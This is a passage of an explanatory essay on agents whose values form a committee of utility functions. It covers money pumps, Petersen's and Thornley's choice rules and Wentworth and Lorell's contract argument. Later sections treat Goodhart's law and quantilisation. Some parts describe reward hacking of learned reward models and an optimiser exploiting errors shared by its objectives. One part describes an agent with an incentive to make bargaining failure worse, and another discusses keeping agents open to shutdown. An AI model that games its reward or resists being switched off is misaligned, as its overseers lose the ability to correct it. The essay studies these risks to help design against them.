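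Bradley's example is a teacher who knows students' marks only roughly. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob and regards Bob and Carol as equal, but can't compare Ann with Carol. Maximality would allow the teacher to give a prize to either Ann or Carol, since nobody ranks above them. Strong maximality allows only Ann, because Carol is no better than Bob, who ranks below Ann. These preferences aren't transitive. Bradley proves that the two rules permit the same options whenever preferences are transitive, as a committee's are.

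Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. A plan is permissible at a given point if

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy earlier.

When the doctor has swapped A for B and is offered A−, keeping B and taking A− both satisfy the first condition. But at the start, A dominated A− and nothing dominated B, so B was more choiceworthy than A− and the doctor must keep it. Like the Caprice Rule, the second condition only breaks ties and never requires the agent to choose an option it ranks lower.

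| Choices the doctor faces | Maximality, one swap at a time | Veto | Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B, then B for A− | A, B or A− | A | A or B |
| A for B, then B for A+ | A, B or A+ | A | B or A+ |

The results depend on how the agent plans. A myopic agent considers only the choice in front of it. A naive agent picks an acceptable plan, starts on it, and may reconsider at each step without predicting whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. If several later choices are acceptable, it works out what to do in each case and compares the results, a method called splitting.

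All the results assume that the agent's preferences contain no circle of options, each ranked at least as high as the next, with a strict preference somewhere in it. A committee always meets this condition. Petersen then proves the following:

| Agent | Rule | When outcomes are certain | When outcomes are uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong maximality | Safe from forcing pumps only | No result given |
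| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Safe from all pumps | Safe if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | Strong maximality | Not always safe | Not always safe |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Safe from all pumps | Safe from all pumps |

"Safe" here means avoiding missed gains as well as losses, which is a stronger guarantee than the veto provides. The condition on naive agents excludes unusual cases, such as someone predicting the agent's plan and acting on the prediction. Naive agents with complete preferences need the same condition. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, since by definition they choose an acceptable plan at the start and carry it out.

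The negative result for sophisticated agents is more surprising because these agents look ahead. But they do so by working backwards, which involves comparing a few options at a time. Given only A and B, strong maximality permits both. If A+ is added, strong maximality excludes A but still permits B. A comparison late in the sequence can therefore permit an option that a comparison of everything available at the start would have excluded. This can't happen with complete preferences, because two options that tie for best in a small set are either both best in a larger set or both beaten.

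### The price of safety

Thornley's and Petersen's rules both make choices depend on history. A doctor who gave up A must refuse A−, while a doctor who started with B may accept it, even though they now have the same options and the same values. This seems a minor drawback, since neither doctor does anything their values forbid. But an agent without a reliable record of what it gave up loses its protection against a sure loss. This could easily happen in an organisation whose staff change between decisions.

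Uncertainty makes it harder to keep track. Suppose the doctor has agreed to toss a fair coin and send A on heads or B on tails, but may still switch to the half-truth C after seeing the result. C is incomparable with both A and B, so switching looks acceptable whichever way the coin lands.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the result either way | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch to C only after heads | 0.2 | 0.7 |
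| Switch to C only after tails | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Switch to C either way | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Keeping the result either way dominates switching either way, while the other two plans are acceptable. So whether the doctor can safely switch after heads depends on what the doctor would have done after tails, which a list of rejected letters doesn't show. The doctor needs a plan for both results and has to stick to it. Petersen's guarantee applies to whole plans, so it assumes a good deal of foresight. A veto committee avoids the problem without a plan, because member 1 blocks the switch after heads and member 2 blocks it after tails.

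Even a good planner can end up worse off when it doesn't know what options it will face. Petersen describes an agent that takes one option and then learns that the path it refused would have led to something better. Complete preferences wouldn't have helped, because the agent was mistaken about the world. He also proves limits on how much an agent can narrow its later choices by remembering what it refused, when new options appear.

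The choice between vetoes and these rules therefore depends on the agent. Vetoes suit an agent that has a poor memory and an acceptable default, if it can tolerate missing some improvements. An agent that can plan and keep records does better with Petersen's rule. Some agents, like a doctor who hasn't drafted anything, have no natural status quo, so a veto gives them no guidance on the first choice.

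### Does avoiding loss require one utility function?

Thornley reviewed the "coherence theorems" that people usually cite and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximise the expected value of a single utility function or risk choosing a dominated strategy. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that such theorems do show this. If they did, a capable agent would eventually stop acting on a set of utility functions that disagree.

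Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they show only that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and a committee's can. The complete class theorem is the most relevant of these results. It shows that, under certain conditions, a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes complete preferences.

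Money-pump arguments could still support completeness, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley doubts the crucial one. Completeness matters even more because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and Independence rely on it. For Continuity, Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. A committee already satisfies these three axioms, so the argument for replacing it with a single utility function must depend on completeness alone.

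The pressure to avoid exploitation may also be weaker than the theory suggests. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, can supply each of the options, and has nothing easier to try, such as lying about what is on offer. Removing every weakness takes effort that a developer could spend on making the agent better informed. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, yet many companies run this way do well in competitive markets. Competition probably pushes agents away from patterns that others often exploit, but an agent can fix those patterns and leave its other comparisons unresolved.

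Learning that an agent maximises some utility function would not tell us much either. If the function may score actions and times as well as results, we can always write one that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. Even someone who keeps paying to end up back where they started maximises such a function. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what its utility function contains or, for a committee, what its members want and how it chooses when they disagree.

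## Whether the members' deals turn the committee into a single maximiser

The members of a veto committee could make deals in advance to recover the improvements that their vetoes block. In 2019 Wentworth thought that a committee could avoid exploitation without ever acting on a single utility function. Four years later, he and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that this was wrong, because members who can sign contracts have a reason to keep signing them until the committee acts on one complete ranking.

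### Giving up a veto each

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza. They sometimes get a chance to swap it for another, and either can veto the swap.

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is incomparable with either topping. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

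Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes in place they never swap, so John expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Now suppose that, before they know which pizza they will start with, each gives up the veto he would have used. They still get anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, so John expects 2 and David expects 2.5.

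The pair now acts on a single ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. A weighted sum of their scores gives the same order for any weight on John's between one-third and two-thirds.

The doctor's members can make the same deal. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the doctor starts with the blunt truth A and can swap it for the falsehood B. In the other, the doctor starts with B and can swap it for the improved truth A+, which has utilities (1.1, 0.1). Each member gets 0.5 on average if the doctor refuses both swaps and 0.55 if the doctor accepts both.

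Whichever pizza John and David start with, the contract makes one of them better off and the other worse off. If they start with mushroom, David gains 2 and John loses 1. With anchovy, John gains 2 and David loses 1. Hare's puzzle about the two boxes has the same structure, so Francis and Gustafsson's argument for taking the bonus also supports signing the contract. Someone who thinks the agent may take either box could turn the contract down. But John and David have no reason to, because each just wants the highest expected score for himself.

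### When one member would give way more often

The simple contract fails if the offers are unbalanced. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time. If John and David each give up their veto, David's expected score falls from 2.6 to 2.2, because he gives way four times as often as John.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the members make a random draw when they sign. Here John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with 25% probability. They still get anchovy 80% of the time, but in the other 20% they now get pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected score rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

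The contract has to be binding, because either John or David will want to back out after the draw. If David keeps his veto, they always end up with anchovy, and John gets 1 instead of the 1.2 he expected without a contract. If David loses his veto, he expects 2.2 instead of 2.6.

The general argument uses the same method. Wentworth and Lorell call a committee's preferences "strongly incomplete" if, for some options X, Y and Z, it prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. The contract adds a preference for Z over X with one probability, and a preference for Y over Z with another. Raising the first probability makes Z more common, and raising the second makes it less common. So the members can set one probability to 1 and adjust the other until Z comes up as often as before. The net effect is that Y sometimes replaces X, which every member prefers.

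If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a single utility function fits them. We can put options in the same group when the committee has no preference between them. Each group then ranks entirely above or entirely below every other group, so we can number the groups in order and use the numbers as utilities. So whenever no single function fits a committee's preferences, the members still have a contract worth signing. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences equivalent to one utility function are stable.

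This conclusion applies to nearly every committee with truly incomparable options. The doctor's committee is strongly incomplete because A+ dominates A while B is incomparable with both, which is the pattern behind the small-improvement argument. Without A+, a coin toss is enough to make the committee strongly incomplete, because a fair toss between A and B dominates the half-truth C, while A is incomparable with both the toss and C.

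Which ranking the members adopt depends on how they bargain. In the balanced case, John could hold out for a contract under which David always gives up his veto and John gives up his own only slightly more than half the time. John would then expect almost 2.25 and David barely more than 2. With the vetoes as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is for both to always give up their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell don't say how the members should settle this, and assume only that the bargaining doesn't break down.

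They present their argument as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives it firmer support with a theorem about an agent that acts for two people. The agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after anything it might observe. Suppose no other policy, including random mixtures of policies, would be better for one person without being worse for the other. The chosen policy then maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. If the two people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed. So if members with the same beliefs sign every contract that would benefit them, the committee will act like a single maximiser.

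### If the members expect different offers

The weights don't stay fixed when the two people disagree about the facts. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

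A robot with fixed weights would not do this. Neither person cares what colour the cake is, so its colour has no effect on the weighted sum once the robot sees it. With some weights, two divisions tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch and Russell show that one person would still be worse off than under the bet. To carry out the bet, the robot must shift its weights towards whoever made the better prediction. If it starts with equal weights and the cake is red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1.

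Wentworth and Lorell recognise that members with different beliefs may find no contract that suits them all, and suggest that bets or insurance might help. Suppose John is 90% sure they will start with mushroom, and David is 90% sure they will start with anchovy. Each expects to give way nine times as often as the other, and no pair of probabilities benefits both. The vetoes already work like a bet, because each gets his way in the case he thinks likely. Unless John and David have something else to trade, they have no reason to complete their preferences.

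This exception matters most when the members are different people, because members that are one agent's values would normally all rely on that agent's beliefs.

### If contracts cost something

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members can sign any contract they like, and they ignore the effort of arranging one. In the balanced case, each person gains 0.5 from the contract, so neither would sign if the effort outweighed that gain. If offers came only one time in a hundred, each would gain 0.005 on average. A large committee might need many such contracts, each with its own terms, and those with the smallest gains may not be worth arranging.

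The members would have no reason to make a deal over some gaps in the committee's preferences. If nobody ever offered pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, John would gain nothing from David giving up his veto, so John would keep his own. The committee's preferences would still be incomplete, but no offer would show that anchovy and pepperoni were incomparable.

Financial markets offer some evidence of how much these costs matter. Most economists think that a real market can't be modelled as a single utility maximiser. If they are right, Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that traders are missing out on gains, and that someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts with obvious benefits and marketing them. That work is also a cost, so a market could go without a single utility function for a long time even if their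 argument is correct.

### Agents that can see the offers coming

John and David consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade, but they look ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and say it would make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process had shaped the preferences of short-sighted traders in advance.

Alternatively, the members could look ahead all the time. If plenty of vegetarians were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David would value mushroom because they could trade it for sausage. But its value would drop as time ran out, or if they learned there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. Their contract would therefore have to specify a policy, not just a ranking of pizzas.

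Thornley objects that the argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent that follows his Caprice Rule compares whole sequences of swaps. If it has mushroom and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it makes at least the first swap without any contract, so it doesn't end up with mushroom. If it doesn't know about the later offer, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't realise this and so has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts the narrower conclusion that a far-sighted designer can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent by filling in some of its missing preferences.

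Even a designer can't always do this. Suppose a short-sighted doctor chooses between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and half the time, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, an improved falsehood at (0.1, 1.1). Picking at random, always picking A and always picking B all carry a 50% chance of missing an improvement. Thornley uses a case like this to show that the designer also needs to know which offers are more likely.

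Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades will be available, so small decision problems with known offers are misleading. Thornley answered that an agent can assign probabilities to the offers and compare the resulting lotteries. Suppose the doctor has A and can swap it for B, with an even chance of a later offer of A+. Swapping, and then accepting A+ if it is offered, has an expected score of 0.55 for each member. Keeping A scores 1 for one member and 0 for the other. The two options are incomparable, so the doctor can keep A without giving up anything that both members would prefer.

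The gain in the pizza example requires planning even earlier, before the agent knows its starting pizza. Each starting pizza comes with just one offer, and an agent that already has mushroom can't compare keeping it with taking anchovy. If it plans beforehand, it can see that accepting both swaps dominates refusing both. A single agent with incomplete preferences can then follow the plan without acting against them, because it never preferred mushroom to anchovy. John did prefer mushroom, so he needs a binding contract to hold him to the deal.

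Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, even if nothing pushes it to complete them. An agent usually has a reason to protect its existing preferences, because if they changed, it would make choices that it now considers worse. That reason doesn't seem to apply to a missing preference. If the agent came to prefer A to B, it would choose A, which it was already willing to do.

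### Trammelling

Petersen uses "trammelling" for a more gradual process, in which repeated choices leave the agent fewer options. A doctor who follows Petersen's rule and has swapped A for B must later refuse A−, the clumsier version of A, even though the committee can't compare A− with B. After enough choices like this, the doctor might act just like someone with a complete ranking.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows from the start what choices it will face. The agent picks one of several permitted plans and carries it out. He compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could have gone to either.

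The agent may also face choices it had never considered. Petersen proves that if these lead only to options that were already available, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among them. If new options appear, the rule can require a particular choice between incomparable options, as when a doctor gives up A for B and only then thinks of A−.

Petersen sets a limit on this effect. He sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. He then proves that the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. If the doctor had one class of truthful letters and another of comforting falsehoods, the choice between the best letter in each class would stay open after any number of earlier decisions.

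This limit often doesn't apply to a committee, because the committee's options can't be sorted this way. Sausage is comparable with both pepperoni and anchovy, but those two aren't comparable with each other. The doctor's letters have the same problem once there is a letter that dominates both A and B. Under a more general result, the agent can still choose freely among the available options if they are all incomparable with one another and no other option dominates any of them. Petersen proves these results only for choices without chance events, so they don't cover random offers like those in the pizza example.

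### What the agent was free to do

Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the first moment and then acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. We may not know in advance which ranking it will be, but Wentworth doesn't think that makes the preferences incomplete in a useful sense, because he cares about what the agent does.

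Petersen answered that what matters is which plans were permitted beforehand. If an agent picks B from A, A+ and B, we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ if given the same choice again. The agent also has no reason to give up anything to make one permitted plan more likely than another, as it would if it preferred one of them.

Petersen gives a case in the same discussion that helps to show what each of them gets right. Suppose the doctor has two patients. The first can receive A or B+, and the second can receive A+ or B. The table adds up each member's scores for the two letters.

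| First letter, second letter | Member 1 | Member 2 | Weights on honesty that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 or more |
| B+, A+ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| B+, B | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.45 or less |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | None |

The doctor may follow any plan except the last, which B+ and A+ dominate. Critch and Russell's theorem implies that each permitted plan is best under some weighting, so Wentworth is right that the doctor's actions will look like a single maximiser's. But no weighting makes all three plans equally good, so Petersen is right that no single utility function describes everything the doctor was free to do.

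Wentworth and Lorell have made a good case that separate members will come to act as one if they share beliefs, look ahead and can easily sign binding contracts. This is compatible with Thornley and Petersen's result that a single agent can avoid dominated plans without first settling on one ranking.

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a follow-up post from October 2023, Wentworth distinguished the preferences a designer feeds into a rule from the preferences the agent's behaviour reveals. He was still unsure whether Petersen's rule would keep the revealed preferences incomplete. This matters for designs that rely on incomplete preferences to keep an AI agent open to shutdown, such as the one Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

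The example of the doctor's two patients suggests that whether the committee becomes a single maximiser depends partly on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the doctor sends A and A+, then unexpectedly faces the same two choices again. A doctor with a fixed weight of 0.7 on honesty would send the same letters again, but one following Petersen's rule could send B+ and B. If the doctor had foreseen both rounds, the rule would forbid this switch, because the four letters would give each member a total of 2.2, while sending B+ and A+ in both rounds would give each member 2.4. So when scores add up over time, an agent that plans more of its future at once has less freedom to favour honesty in one decision and kindness in the next, and behaves more like an agent with one fixed weighting.

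## What strong optimisation does to each rule

A doctor with three letters can check each one carefully, but an agent that plans far ahead may search through millions of plans, and nobody can check how each utility function scores all of them. Some of those scores will be wrong, and a search for the highest score tends to find the ones that are too high.

### Why search finds errors

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so no single estimate is biased. But the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three estimates averages 0.85. With 1,000 options, it averages about 3.2. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that takes its estimates at face value should expect the option it chooses to be worse than estimated.

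Better data and models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies policies chosen using a model fitted to past data, including a simulated refugee-matching system. The model can predict large benefits that don't exist even if it is accurate and has the right form, the past data came from random assignment, and the analysts split their data to evaluate the policy.

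An agent that overestimates the value of its choice may still have chosen well. If all the errors are about the same size, the option with the highest estimate is also the best bet. Options with much larger errors than the rest are more dangerous, because a strong search will pick them out. This is one way to understand Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A university department that starts rewarding publications may get more good research at first, but its researchers may later publish several versions of the same paper.

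Learned reward functions are especially vulnerable to strong optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that it pushes a model towards outputs that the reward function's training data barely covered. Superficial features that used to accompany good answers can then dominate the score.

The damage depends on how common extreme errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error, and calculates the average of G among options whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve and G varies more, this average keeps rising with the threshold. For example, if G has twice the variance of an independent error, G makes up about two-thirds of a very high score. The score becomes a poor guide to which of the top options is best, but they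 are all very good.

The result is worse if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, because a very high score then usually comes from a large error. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors also tend to occur with low true values, and the average true value of the selected options falls towards its minimum. They suggest that combining several scores might help, but leave open how to combine them.

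### Values left out of the objective

The error may be that the objective omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world for a person who cares about L of the world's attributes. The robot's objective includes only J of them, with J < L. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and improving any attribute uses up limited resources.

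They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes. That would raise its score, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends up with about 7.1 on each of those two and 0 on the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

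A further theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, the conditions are that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that real attributes may not be able to fall that far. Suppose happiness x and beauty y matter equally, neither can go below 0, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends up at about (4.25, 0). That is a loss if it started at (3, 3), but a small gain if it started at (2, 2). The theorem's conditions also exclude any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

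Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the incomplete objective must then leave the person worse off than doing nothing. The condition is believable for things like health or freedom, which people would not give up entirely for more of something else.

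The same reasoning applies to a weighted sum of members that all omit the same attribute, because the sum is also an incomplete objective. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, and an incomplete objective to a deal made without some of those people.

An objective that includes every attribute can also fail under strong optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximising such an objective leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. These states can differ greatly in value, and the paper proves that some objective of this kind leads to the worst of them. In its example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices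 satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The same problem arises when an agent combines the right utility functions using the wrong weights.

Cross and colleagues also consider testing an objective against human values on a sample of states. They prove that, however strict the test, some objective passes it and still gives its highest score to the worst possible state, because a narrow enough spike in the scores will hardly ever show up in the sample. They acknowledge that such an objective is unnatural, and their theorem doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

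*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable maximiser will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect objective can still improve on the way things are now.

### Every rule on the same options

Suppose the three members of a committee are estimates of what one person wants. Option O is an ordinary improvement, option X exploits an error in member 1, and option S exploits an error that all three members share.

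| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 100 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 | −5 |

The next table shows what each rule picks before and after the search finds S. All members count equally, and the agent can't use lotteries unless the rule itself is a lottery.

| Rule | Without S | With S |
|---|---|---|
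| Sum of the raw scores | X | X |
| Sum after range or variance normalisation | O | S |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | O or X | S or X |
| Maximin | O | S |
| Minimax regret | X | X |
| Nash bargaining from the status quo | O | S |
| Veto from the status quo | O | S |
| Majority vote | O | S |
| Proportional chances without deals | O two-thirds of the time, X one-third | S two-thirds of the time, X one-third |

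The raw sum picks X because X averages 30 and O averages 2. Range normalisation picks O instead because it shrinks member 1's huge score to 1, which gives X an average of 0.33 and O an average of 0.67.

Minimax regret does badly for a cautious rule. Choosing O gives member 1 a regret of 98, while choosing X gives the others a regret of 7, so the rule prefers X to O. Because it is designed to avoid missing a large gain, it easily chooses badly when the gain isn't real.

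Maximality permits X because member 1 ranks it above everything else. E-admissibility also permits it, because X ranks first under any weighting that gives member 1 more than one-fifteenth of the total weight.

Nash bargaining rules out choosing X with certainty, because members 2 and 3 would lose by it. If the agent can use lotteries, the Nash solution is to choose X with a probability of about 8% and O otherwise. Even if member 1's score for X were raised to a trillion, that probability would stay below 10%, so bargaining limits the error's influence without removing it.

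Once the search finds S, every rule that had picked O picks S instead. On the members' scores, S is indistinguishable from a real improvement. Even maximality, the most permissive rule in the table, now excludes O because S dominates it, so no rule permits O, the only option that would help.

A committee therefore protects the agent only if enough members score the bad option correctly. One is enough under maximin or a veto, but majority vote requires more than half. If member 2 also scored X at 100, majority vote and range normalisation would switch to X, while maximin and the veto would still choose O. Under maximality, a single mistaken member can keep a bad option permissible.

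Requiring every member to approve works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three members overrates one bad option in a hundred. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only one in a million, so a search through 10,000 bad options will probably find none that they all approve. A search through ten million will find about ten. If the members also share a blind spot that covers one bad option in a thousand, the search through ten million will find about 10,000 bad options that they all approve because of it, and adding more members with the same blind spot won't reduce that number.

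Neth makes a similar point about combining several incomplete objectives, which can all omit an attribute that nobody can measure. Even rival moral theories can share an error if they rely on the same agent's factual beliefs. If the agent wrongly thinks that a drug is safe, every theory will overrate giving it to a patient.

### Baselines, copies and deadlock

The rules that rejected X can still fail if the status quo changes. Suppose a crisis lowers its utility to −10 for every member. All three members now prefer X to the status quo, so none vetoes it if it is offered first. Member 1 will then veto any move from X to O. Nash bargaining also switches to X, because the product of the gains is 110 × 5 × 5 = 2,750 for X and 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 for O.

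An agent may be able to cause such a change itself. Suppose it can arrange for members 2 and 3 to get −10 if bargaining fails, while member 1 still gets 0. The products are then 2,500 for X and 288 for O. An agent that maximises the product has a reason to make failure worse, even if nobody intends a threat, because that makes every gain look larger. Fixing the disagreement point before the agent acts removes this incentive, although a fixed point will gradually go out of date.

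Using a random dictator lottery as the disagreement point is no safer in this example. Member 1 has a one-in-three chance of deciding alone, so it won't accept any deal that gives X a chance smaller than that.

Rules that count members are vulnerable to copies. If someone adds two copies of member 1, three of the five members favour X, so majority vote picks X, as does range normalisation with equal weights. Making the copies share a single weight fixes this, but brings back the question of when two members count as one.

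Copies don't affect maximin or a veto, which depend only on whether any member gives an option a low score. But these rules let any new member block every change. A fourth member that scored the status quo at 0 and all other options at −1 would keep the agent at the status quo.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect as the committee grows. Suppose each member independently approves a real improvement 90% of the time. Ten members will all approve it about 35% of the time, and fifty members only about 0.5% of the time. Adding members with vetoes blocks more bad options, but with enough of them the agent also rejects almost every good one.

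Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains an extreme case of this paralysis. If the robot may do anything that raises its score, it could destroy a vast amount of an attribute the score omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. A person who wants to maximise the worst-case outcome should therefore switch the robot off immediately.

A more useful result follows from assuming that the robot never wastes resources. The person gives it an objective made up of the attributes that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use, and updates the objective as priorities shift. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement. If it can also hold the omitted attributes constant, suitable updates to its objective lead to the best feasible state.

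Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and know how much it matters at each point. A designer who could do that would have little need for an incomplete objective. Neth considers the more modest approach of stopping the agent whenever things get worse and then trying a better objective. People would have to notice the harm in time, which is difficult if it appears late or has several possible causes. The agent would also have to let them switch it off.

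### Treating the objective as evidence

A robot can also be cautious where its designer's instructions leave room for doubt. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. If she really wants w, the probability that she writes down w̃ is proportional to

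exp(β × the expected value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training).

A higher β means a more reliable designer. The robot uses the reward function it was given to infer a probability for each one the designer might have wanted. A sample of these candidates is in effect a committee of reward functions.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass, but she forgets that lava exists. The training maps contain no lava, but about 5% of the squares in the test maps do. Any reward or penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the candidate reward functions disagree about it. Maximising the average reward over the candidates would ignore this disagreement, so the robot plans for the worst candidate. It entered lava much less often than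 a robot that took the designer's reward function literally.

Maximin always needs a common zero for the candidates' scales, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Setting zero at the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. If zero is set at the starting state instead, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.

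They also found it much safer to pick the worst candidate separately at each step than to pick one for the whole route. A small sample may not contain any candidate that gives a low score to every kind of dangerous terrain.

The robot's caution applies to good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. The method also assumes that at least one candidate is close to what she wants. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, for example, there might be no simple weighting of those values that represented her wishes. All the candidates could then be wrong about the same thing, which is the same problem as with S.

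### Searching less hard

Quantilisation limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to maximising. MIRI's post announcing her work, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

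A q-quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from sampling actions directly from the base distribution. This bound holds for any harm the utility function leaves out, even if nobody has thought of it.

Suppose one action in a thousand in the base distribution is like S, and all three members rank such actions above the rest. A maximising agent will always choose one of them under any of the rules that picked S. A 0.1-quantiliser will choose one only 1% of the time, so quantilisation gives some protection against errors that all the members share. A quantiliser could also use a committee to rank the actions. Ranking by maximin would put actions like X near the bottom, and the random choice would limit the risk from actions like S.

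The value of q has to be well above the share of badly overrated actions. If q were 0.001 in this example, the agent would choose an action like S every time. But a larger q makes the agent less useful, because the same limit applies to brilliant ideas. A 0.1-quantiliser would choose a one-in-a-million plan to cure a disease at most once in 100,000 tries.

The guarantee also depends on a reasonably safe base distribution. MIRI warns that quantilisers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The base distribution may then contain large harms that large benefits usually offset, and the quantiliser could make the harms more likely without keeping all the benefits.

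Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Over two separate choices, a 0.1-quantiliser can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. Over six, it can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely. Applying the rule once to the whole sequence would limit the factor to ten, but the agent would have to plan all six choices together.

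## Experiments with several learned reward models

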